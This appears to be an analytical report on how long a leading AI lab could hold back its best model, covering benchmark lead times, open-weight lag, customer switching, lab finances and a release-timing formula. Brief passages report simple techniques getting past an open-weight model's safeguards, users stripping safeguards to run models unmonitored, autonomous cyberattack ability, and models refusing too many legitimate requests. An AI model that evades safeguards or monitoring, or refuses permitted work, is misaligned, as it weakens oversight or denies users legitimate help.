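In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led the ECI at 169, with Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Epoch AI's September trend had projected a top score of about 168 by then, with a 90% prediction interval that reached 174, so the jump was unusually large.

At 14 ECI points a year, OpenAI would need 4.3 months to make up Anthropic's five-point lead, and Google would need 6.9 months to make up an eight-point lead. Progress may now be faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's ECI scores had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. If OpenAI and Google improved at 28 points a year, they would need only 2.1 and 3.4 months, respectively.

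OpenAI responded eight days later, on 17 November, with GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis scored it five points above GPT-6 Astra and about two above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but below Fable 5.2. Anthropic still led OpenAI, but its lead was shrinking, and Google was a close third.

Over the twelve record-setting models, the second lab typically caught up after 3.3 months and the third after about five and a half. The second lab's delay varied more, from 16 days to seven months, compared with 79 days to about eight months for the third. The second lab was Google in five cases, Anthropic in four and OpenAI in three, so a leader cannot estimate its lead by watching a single competitor.

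One rival willing to sell a comparable model is enough to undermine withholding, so the second lab matters most, and the third matters only if the second cannot or will not sell. A leader that counted on the typical lead of 3.3 months would have run a considerable risk, because a rival had matched its model within seven weeks in four of the twelve cases.

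## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Even if every closed lab held back its best model, the leader would still face competition from open-weight developers. The strongest are Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Estimates of how far their models trail the best closed models vary from under two months to about ten, mostly because analysts use different tests.

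### Epoch AI's two averages

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded down to three in its headline. The 90% confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI drew one curve of ECI scores over time for open-weight models and another for the frontier, then averaged the time between them at the scores both had reached. The average difference in score at the same date was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

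The gap varied widely over those years. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, matched the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no closed model pulled ahead until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

From January to late May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, with a capability gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval, and Epoch AI had also switched from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days, which gives a longer lag.

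### Public tests and private ones

Open-weight models look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, than on private ones. Nine public and eight private benchmarks have results for enough open-weight and closed models to compare the two. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a benchmark and an open-weight model reaching the same score, usually measured at every 5%. In the spring of 2026, based on about 110 such comparisons, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Both gaps were smallest when DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025 and had grown since.

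The most likely reason open-weight models trail further on private tests than on public ones is that their training targets the public tests, but two measurement errors may also contribute. Evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured copy scores lower than it should. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have raised the closed models' scores. Both errors would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is, so the estimate of 8 to 10 months may be somewhat too high.

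The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found a similar difference with a single model. In DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran nine benchmarks from a set it had fixed in advance, two of them with private questions, and found that V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public benchmark, so bad configuration probably doesn't explain the lower result.

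V4 Pro came closer to Opus 4.6 on a public coding test than on a private one. On the public SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro solved 74% of the problems and Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern two months later. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives it 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

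### Whether catch-up time halves with each era

Cloutier and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that open-weight models take half as long to catch up with closed ones in each new era of AI as in the one before. For each of their three eras, they compared models on benchmarks that mattered at the time. The best result on each benchmark counts as 100 and the others are scaled in proportion, so if the best model solved 80% of a test, a model that solved 60% would score 75. A model's composite score is the unweighted average of its benchmark scores. In the early scaling era, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a composite of 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2-70B had 39.9.

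Catch-up time is the time between the release of an era's first important closed model and the release of an open-weight model that scores as high. Llama 3.1-405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 17 months. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

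Three eras allow only two comparisons, and the second depends on which closed model represents the agentic era. The time fell by 44% if that model is Opus 4.5, but by only 29% if it is GPT-5.2. There is a good case for using GPT-5.2, which came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the composite. Cloutier and colleagues picked the models by hand and concede that the choice is subjective.

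The 8.5-month figure for the reasoning era is also questionable. On several other benchmarks, the original DeepSeek-R1 crossed thresholds only 4.3 months after o1-preview became the first model to cross them. If 4.3 months is the right figure, catch-up time did not fall in the next era.

Another weakness of the composite, which Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge, is that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the composite, but they preferred Fable for their daily work, partly for this reason and partly because of the tools Anthropic had built around it. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, so the composite implies a lag of at most 37 days, compared with 133 days on the ECI.

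Followers may only appear faster because leading labs now spend longer on safety tests before release. Cloutier and colleagues reply that GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, whereas the delay for Fable 5 was about 114 days even if its parent model, Mythos, finished training in mid-February. Their answer is fair, but it compares only two models.

Even if the time followers take to match a leading model has really halved, the leaders have already replaced that model by the time it is matched. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.7 and OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro. Another halving would bring the time down to about 2.4 months, less than the three months Epoch AI allows for a new training run. Followers could be that quick only if they were already training a comparable model when the leader's model appeared.

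### Cyber capabilities

Governments have measured the lag most carefully in cyberattack skills, where a few months can determine whether defenders fix a flaw before attackers find it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short, single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

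UK AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. In separate tests, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber skills but was two months further behind in overall ability.

Neither result showed how quickly open-weight models would match the next generation. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had ever recorded. When CAISI and UK AISI later tested Kimi K3, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 had scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

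In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models using a version of the ECI that covers only cyber skills. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the four months UK AISI found for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, possibly because open-weight developers had yet to match the jumps of April. But the two figures come from different tests, so they are weak evidence that the gap had widened again.

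An open-weight model can acquire a dangerous ability before it equals the leader on average. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. Less than six months earlier, Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as the first model with that ability. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and had a reason to stress the danger, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports similar evidence. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

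### The gap between the United States and China

The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so commentators often use one number for both the open-closed gap and the US-China gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measured the US-China gap in July, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on a preliminary ECI score, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

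Chinese developers' closed models were no better than their open ones. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which customers could use only as a service, had an ECI of 149.1. Two open-weight models released within three weeks of it scored slightly higher, GLM-5.1 at 149.9 and Kimi K2.6 at 151.6.

By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by 177 days in early December 2026, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed it by 93. The gap between open and closed models within the United States was therefore almost twice as long as the gap between the United States and China. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that no American open-weight model could compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance.

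Part of the American gap is a business decision. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it began selling GPT-5. In Epoch AI's May scores, gpt-oss-120b has 140.8 and GPT-5 has 150. That gap of about nine points between OpenAI's own open and closed models is about as large as the average gap across the industry in early 2026.

If Meta or another leading American lab published its best weights, the open-weight lag could immediately shrink to that lab's distance from the leader, with no change in the gap between the United States and China. Something close to this happened when Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Until then, Chinese open-weight models had been notably further behind the closed frontier than American ones.

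Both gaps describe the past, but a leader deciding how long to withhold a model needs a forecast. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview had an ECI of 161 and projected when Chinese labs would match it. The central estimates were 8.6 months after the model's April announcement for Moonshot and 8.8 months for Z.ai, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. These projections are longer than the past gap because Mythos Preview was a large jump.

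Moonshot may have been quicker than forecast. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and outscored Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. scaling01 put Fable 5 within about a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI. This is only a rough check on the forecast, because Artificial Analysis' scales tend to show open-weight models closer to the frontier than the ECI does.

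### Why the estimates differ and which to use

DeepSeek V4 Pro alone produced lags from two months to eight and a half.

| Tests | Closed model at a similar level | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |
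| US government's set of nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| ECI, September scores | GPT-5 | 8.5 months |

The model and its release date are the same in every row, so the tests account for nearly all of the difference. DeepSeek chose which results to report. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index in July. Open-weight models do well on such tasks, and developers can train for them. The lags are longest on private questions and on long tasks that require a model to keep to a plan. But open-weight models trailed by only about seven months on one private test, Epoch AI's test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

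A leader worried about losing customers needs to know when an open-weight model will do their work as well as its own model does. Public benchmarks understate that lag. Six months, the figure from Epoch AI's strict comparison, is a reasonable estimate for the first half of 2026. CAISI and Cloutier and colleagues both found that GLM-5.2 took that long to reach GPT-5.2's level. Kimi K3 trailed by 4.4 months on the ECI, which suggests that the lag has been somewhat shorter since July.

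Open-weight models trail the leader by four to six months, so they usually arrive after the second closed lab, which typically catches up in 3.3 months, and at about the same time as the third. For most of the leader's customers, then, the first alternative will be a closed rival. Customers who care mainly about price may switch to an open-weight model before it is fully as good as the leader's.

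For dangerous capabilities, it is safer to assume a shorter lag, based on tests of the particular danger. In cyber, UK AISI's lower estimate of four months is safer for planning, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once, while a business wants a model that succeeds nearly every time. Kimi K3 finished the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and that could be enough for a patient criminal. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

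### How an open-weight rival differs from a closed one

An open-weight developer that is short of chips can still take customers from the leader because other companies can host its model, whereas a closed rival can sell only as much as its own chips allow. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Fireworks, one such host, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day, twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March.

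Companies that host an open-weight model did not pay to train it, and any of them can undercut the others, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of chips and electricity. A closed lab also has to charge enough to recover its training costs. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 could both reliably solve, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12.

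Closed labs can respond with smaller models. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less to 41% more expensive.

Hosting the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released under a custom licence, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a personal computer. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with a frontier model's performance within a year.

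People can also keep using published weights whatever the developer or its government later decides. UK AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it, which makes the risk of misuse permanent. Some customers value this permanence. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, some of them on their own machines, partly because nobody could change the model while they were working with it.

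## What a lab loses when a rival's product is better

Customers compare only products on sale, so a leading lab that withholds its best model starts to lose business when a rival's product becomes better than the leader's latest release. This can happen long before the rival matches the withheld model.

Suppose a leader sells a model with an ECI of 160 and keeps one at 170 for its own staff. The best rival's product scores 157 and improves by 14 points a year. The rival will overtake the leader's product in under three months but will need about eleven months to reach the level of the hidden model. If the leader sold a model at 165 instead, its product would stay ahead for almost seven months, and it could still keep its best model to itself.

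The harm to the leader after that depends on the third and fourth premises, that customers will move to the rival and that the leader cannot do without them. Payment records show that business customers move quickly, but price and the tools around a model often matter more to them than which model scores highest.

### How fast business customers move

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts how many of its American customers pay each AI lab. Its data cover more than 70,000 businesses. Сизов points out in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (2026) that the sample leans towards technology companies and misses large enterprises that use other payment providers.

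In November 2025, the month Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the share of businesses paying OpenAI fell by one point to 34.8%, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*. Google gained 0.7 points and Anthropic 0.8. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and its share for that month was 36.8%, one point higher than before the fall. Changes this small may have had causes other than the model releases.

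The next shift was much larger. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that between December and April, Anthropic's share doubled from 16.7% to 34.4%, while OpenAI's fell to 32.3%. On net, OpenAI lost about one in eight of its paying business customers.

First-time buyers switched fastest. *The AI spending flip* (Axios, 2026) reports that in early December, spending by companies new to AI split 60/40 in OpenAI's favour. By early January the split was even, and by mid-March Anthropic had 73%. The reversal took about three and a half months, roughly as long as the second lab typically needs to match a leader's model.

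Existing customers mostly began by adding a second supplier. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that each lab was losing about 4% of its business customers a month in January, and that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. By May, 52% of the businesses using either lab used both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). Together with the April shares, this implies that about 23% of all businesses paid both labs, up from 16% in January. The share paying only OpenAI had fallen from about 20% to under 10%, and the share paying only Anthropic had risen from about 4% to 12%.

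OpenAI lost these customers even though it led the ECI, a general index. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* describes OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, as cheaper than Claude Code and roughly as good, at a time when Anthropic was turning away business for lack of computing power. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, speculated that Claude had become fashionable. Cloutier and colleagues' explanation, that Anthropic had built a better product around its model, seems at least as likely.

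### How much revenue goes with them

A business can move most of its work to another lab without cancelling anything, so a count of customers misses the shift. In May 2026, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of hundreds of engineers at Rippling, an HR software company, and OpenAI's did 16%. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reported that by October, Anthropic's share had fallen to 18% and OpenAI's had risen to 52%. Rippling's chief executive said that OpenAI had proved cheaper.

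Replit, which sells a tool for building software with AI, moved most of its AI spending from Anthropic to OpenAI in 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises The Information's account of the deal. Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic would not renew an earlier discount unless Replit committed to spending more. OpenAI offered more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year. Replit changed its code in a few hours and moved its products in a few days.

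Both cases show how quickly customers can leave once they have a reason, though neither shows them leaving because a rival had a more capable model. A clearly better product would also give customers a reason to leave. Replit resells AI inside its own product, so its profit depends on what it pays the labs, which gives it more reason than most businesses to switch. Cursor, another reseller, moved work away from Anthropic after being bought by SpaceX, which makes the competing Grok models.

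A $100 million annual contract is only about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. But *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that, among companies in Ramp's data, 1% provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the group. If that 1% moved a tenth of its spending elsewhere, the two labs would lose 8% of this revenue. Most of these top customers are venture-funded companies in technology, finance and technical services, so a product that suits one of them may well attract many others.

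A lab can also lose revenue without losing customers if it cuts prices to keep them. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. Kharazian told Fortune (2026) that labs had been forced to cut prices and that customers were also choosing cheaper, simpler models. OpenAI had cut the price of one such model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. Labs sold more tokens over the same period, which partly offset the lower prices.

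Chinese open-weight models have added to the pressure on prices but have replaced few subscriptions. According to Axios, they were several of the most used models in June 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Yet only 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI that month used such services, and 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The risk to the labs is greater than the 5.8% share implies, because these businesses spent about 23 times as much on AI per employee as the median business in the data.

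### How much comes back when the first lab answers

OpenAI recovered spending faster than it recovered customers. In August 2026, Kharazian said that its sales to businesses were growing faster than Anthropic's, and credited GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that developers increasingly chose by default. By late October, Parekh reported, Ramp's figures showed the two labs about level in spending. Anthropic still had more customers. Between June and October, its share of businesses rose from 42.4% to 44.8%, while OpenAI's rose from 39.5% to 40.6%. (Both series run several points above the spring figures, so the two periods cannot be joined.)

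OpenAI gained this ground during a summer when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top ECI score. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month and 11.4% of the money they spent on them. GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of its revenue from these customers. For many buyers, Fable 5's extra capability was not worth its price of about $10 per million tokens, twice that of Sol, and Anthropic's requirement that customers let it store their data for 30 days.

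Kharazian found that the labs' stronger models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October. A leader with a good second-best model may therefore lose little by withholding its best one, but it would lose a great deal if all its strong models fell behind.

Winning customers back was also expensive. Parekh notes that OpenAI expected its computing costs to exceed its revenue in 2026 even as it offered these discounts, so the business it regained was less profitable than what it had lost. By November, Anthropic was also offering big discounts, according to The Information's *Anthropic Is Pushing New Products, and Big Discounts*.

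### What slows switching and what speeds it

Large customers promise to spend a set amount in return for a discount and have little reason to leave until they have spent it, so rivals get their chance when the contract ends. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* explains that Anthropic has been strict about ending discounts once a customer has used all the tokens it bought, which created an opening for OpenAI. A leader whose big contracts have months left can therefore keep its customers with a weaker product for longer than one whose contracts are about to expire.

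Customers find it harder to leave a lab's own coding tool than its model, and OpenAI has tried to overcome this with discounts and free credits. Parekh reports that OpenAI offered the training company DataCamp 40% off its models if DataCamp replaced Claude Code with Codex. Atomicwork, which automates IT support, used free credits to train new engineers on Codex, but still expected to spend about $2 million on Claude Code in 2026, against almost $300,000 on Codex.

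Customers may also stay with a product out of habit. The venture-capital firm a16z has observed that some AI products keep an unusually large share of their earliest users, possibly because those users found what they needed and stopped looking. If this is common, the first lab to make a task practical could keep many customers after a rival matches it. However, a16z invests in AI products, and its observation concerns only some of them.

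A new supplier may also need approval from a customer's security and legal staff, especially if it would store confidential data. This obstacle has become less important as more businesses have opened accounts with both labs and so have already approved the alternative. Cloud services reduce it further by offering models from several developers under one contract. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, expanded access to OpenAI's models on its Bedrock service in April 2026. Several business leaders told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model.

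Services that route each task to a suitable model make switching even easier because customers don't have to choose a single supplier, but only 6.4% of businesses that spent money on AI used them in August. Anthropic's shortage of chips in early 2026 probably also slowed switching, by keeping some business at OpenAI that would otherwise have left.

### How much loss a leader could bear

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, 47% more than in the second. Its growth had nonetheless slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million after spending $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

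The table estimates roughly what a worse product could have cost Anthropic in the third quarter, under two assumptions about its expenses. Parekh reports that Anthropic has told partners its gross margin on existing models is around 75%, so serving customers uses about 25% of revenue. If sales fall, the company may save that share of the lost revenue, or it may still have to pay for the chips.

| Quarterly revenue | Operating loss if serving costs fall with sales | Operating loss if no costs fall |
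|---|---|---|
| $17.0 billion (actual) | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 10% lower | $1.8 billion | $2.3 billion |
| No growth since the second quarter | $4.7 billion | $6.0 billion |

Anthropic could probably survive a quarter like the one in the last row if investors expected growth to resume, but its long-term obligations make a lasting slowdown much more dangerous. The company has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its sales keep growing or investors keep supplying money.

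Withholding the best model would by itself cost much less. If Fable 5's 11.4% share of business spending had held across all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the model would have brought in about $640 million a month. Withholding it would have cost less than that, because many of its buyers would have used Opus instead. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, when it was restricting access to Mythos Preview and selling other models.

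Anthropic's legal structure gives its managers some freedom to accept such a loss. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore could not vote to force a release, but they could sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the US government's delay of releases in June 2026 "hugely bearish" for investors.

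Customers have already influenced how tightly Anthropic restricts its models. Shortly before its share sale, it updated Fable and Mythos to address complaints that the models refused too many legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic's safeguards would now interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions, though more accurate detection of misuse could explain part of that fall. By contrast, OpenAI was preparing at about the same time to sell GPT-6 Astra widely while limiting its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

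OpenAI is less able to wait than Anthropic because it was already spending more on computing than it earned. In spring 2026, its finance chief privately questioned whether it could pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster, according to a report cited by Axios.

Google is in a much stronger position and could hold back a leading model for longer than either rival, though so far it has seldom had one. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, so a loss the size of Anthropic's in the third quarter would have used up about two days of that profit. Google also includes Gemini in its Workspace office software at no extra charge, and customers who came for email and documents are unlikely to leave because its AI is a few months behind. Google still has to compete, because people increasingly ask chatbots questions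 they once typed into its search engine.

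## Calculating how long a model could be held back

A rival that wants to match a leader's model has to build a comparable one, and it may then hold that model back for a while itself. Suppose the leader's staff begin using a new model at month 0 and the company releases it at month h. The rival's staff have an equally capable model at month L, and the rival releases it after a further delay of r months. The exclusive window closes at month L + r, which leaves this public gap, G:

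G = L + r − h, so L + r = G + h

A short gap between release dates can mean that the rival is close or that the leader waited. Suppose a rival finishes a comparable model four months after the leader and tests it for two months before release, giving the leader an exclusive window of six months. If the leader released its model two months after finishing it, the gap between release dates would be four months. If the leader waited five months, the gap would be one month, although the rival would be just as far behind.

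Published gaps therefore understate the exclusive window by however long the leader held the model before release. If the leaders had used their models internally for two months before release, the second closed lab's typical gap of 3.3 months would mean a window of 5.3 months. GPT-4 is an extreme case. OpenAI held it for six months and it then topped the ECI for about a year, so the window was about 18 months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before release.

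### A steady lead and a sudden jump

If both labs improve at the same steady pace, the rival's newest product matches what the leader's staff were using L + r months earlier, and the leader's newest product matches what its staff were using h months earlier. The leader's product therefore stays ahead as long as h is smaller than L + r.

At 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lead equals seven points. A leader that held back every model for two months would sell a product 4.7 points better than its rival's. If it held back every model for six months, the two products would be level, and at eight months its product would be 2.3 points worse. A leader can therefore hold models back for as long as its lead lasts before its product falls behind.

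Real labs release models at intervals, which shortens the time a leader can hold one back. If the leader replaces its product every three months, each model ages three months while on sale. With a six-month window, a leader that never wanted to fall behind could therefore hold each model back for only three months. This limit is slightly too strict, because the rival's products also age between releases.

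The leader can also sell distilled versions of its best model rather than an old one. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, quotes a participant who expected labs to do this. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. The leader could keep the original model internal for as long as the distilled versions kept up with the rival's product.

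After an unusually large advance, a steady rate of progress is a poor predictor of when a rival will catch up. At 14 points a year, a rival ten points behind would need 8.6 months, but it may take less time if it is already training a model that makes the same jump, or more if it lacks the idea that made the jump possible. The second lab has taken anywhere from 16 days to seven months to match past records. The leader needs to know when a rival will release a comparable model, but it can at most estimate how likely that is in each coming month.

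### Weighing another month against the risk of being second

The decision can then be made one month at a time, using four quantities:

- b is the monthly benefit of holding the model, from faster research and from safety work.
- m is the monthly profit the lab gives up by not selling it.
- K is the one-time loss from releasing second instead of first.
- λ(t) is the chance that a rival releases a comparable model in month t, if none has done so before.

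Another month of waiting brings b − m, and it carries an expected loss of λ(t) times K. Waiting pays while

b − m > λ(t)K

Suppose the net benefit of waiting, b − m, is $1 billion a month and being second would cost $10 billion. The chance that a rival releases in a given month starts at zero and rises by two percentage points each month. After five months it is 10%, so the expected cost of waiting another month is 10% of $10 billion, or $1 billion. This equals the benefit of waiting, so the leader should release then.

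Under these assumptions, if the leader plans to release at month 5, there is still a 22% chance that a rival will release first. The table compares that plan with others, where an immediate release counts as zero.

| Planned release | Chance that a rival is first | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 9% | $2.1 billion |
| Month 5 | 22% | $2.4 billion |
| Month 7 | 39% | $2.1 billion |
| Month 10 | 63% | $1.1 billion |

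Releasing two months too early or too late costs only about $300 million, so a lab doesn't need to estimate the best date precisely. K, the cost of being second, matters more. If it were $20 billion, the best date would be month 2.5.

The $10 billion is roughly what two quarters without growth would have cost Anthropic at its size in late 2026. The $1 billion is harder to justify. Claude Fable 5 probably brought in less than about $640 million a month in extra revenue, and even less in profit, so m for a similar model would be a few hundred million dollars. The gains to research and safety would have to be worth well over $1 billion a month to leave a net benefit that large.

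If the chance of a rival's release were the same every month, the costs and benefits of waiting would never change, so the leader should either release at once or hold the model until a rival moves. At a constant 5%, waiting costs $0.5 billion a month and brings $1 billion, so the leader should hold the model. At a constant 15%, waiting costs $1.5 billion a month and still brings $1 billion, so the leader should release it.

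An intermediate release date makes sense only if the risk rises or the benefit falls over time. The risk may rise, as in the example, because rivals need time to finish a training run. The benefit may fall because testers find the most serious problems early and defenders repair the easiest flaws first. If the net benefit started at $2 billion a month and fell by $250 million each month, a leader facing a constant 10% risk would release after four months.

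*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of economic theory, describes a more elaborate analysis that reaches the same kind of balance. In it, a firm adopts a new technology once the risk of being pre-empted plus the earnings it loses by waiting equals the value of what it would learn by waiting, or λK + m = b in the notation used here.

Past releases give a rough idea of λ. Of the twelve models that set an ECI record, other labs matched about one in six of those still unmatched in each of the first three months after release. In the fourth month, they matched four of the remaining seven. If K were $10 billion, a risk of one in six would have an expected cost of $1.7 billion a month, more than the net benefit in the example.

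Those months are counted from public release. If the leaders had already used the models for two months, the one-in-six risk would apply to months three to five of internal use, and the risk before that could have been lower. But a model that a rival beat before its release never set a record, so the data leave it out and can't show how often a leader waited too long.

### What counts as a benefit of waiting

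The safety part of b is the hardest to estimate. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate it for cyberattacks in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In their calculation, a lab gives a new model to defenders immediately and to everyone else, including attackers, some weeks later. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build a working attack, or work backwards from the patch. Attackers would therefore finish sooner if both sides got the model on the same day, and the defenders' head start makes up for this.

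Each step has a fixed probability of succeeding in any given week. Landolt and colleagues had five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimate these probabilities from benchmark results. The estimated chance of turning a known flaw into an attack in a given week rose from 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 26% with Claude Mythos Preview. The lab's payoff is the damage defenders avoid, minus a fixed cost for each week of delay.

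For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks when defenders had two flaws to deal with and 12 weeks when they had one. The 24-week head start reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The best length depends heavily on the weekly cost of delay, a value Landolt and colleagues had to assume because no public data exist. When they tried a range of costs, higher costs shortened the best head start.

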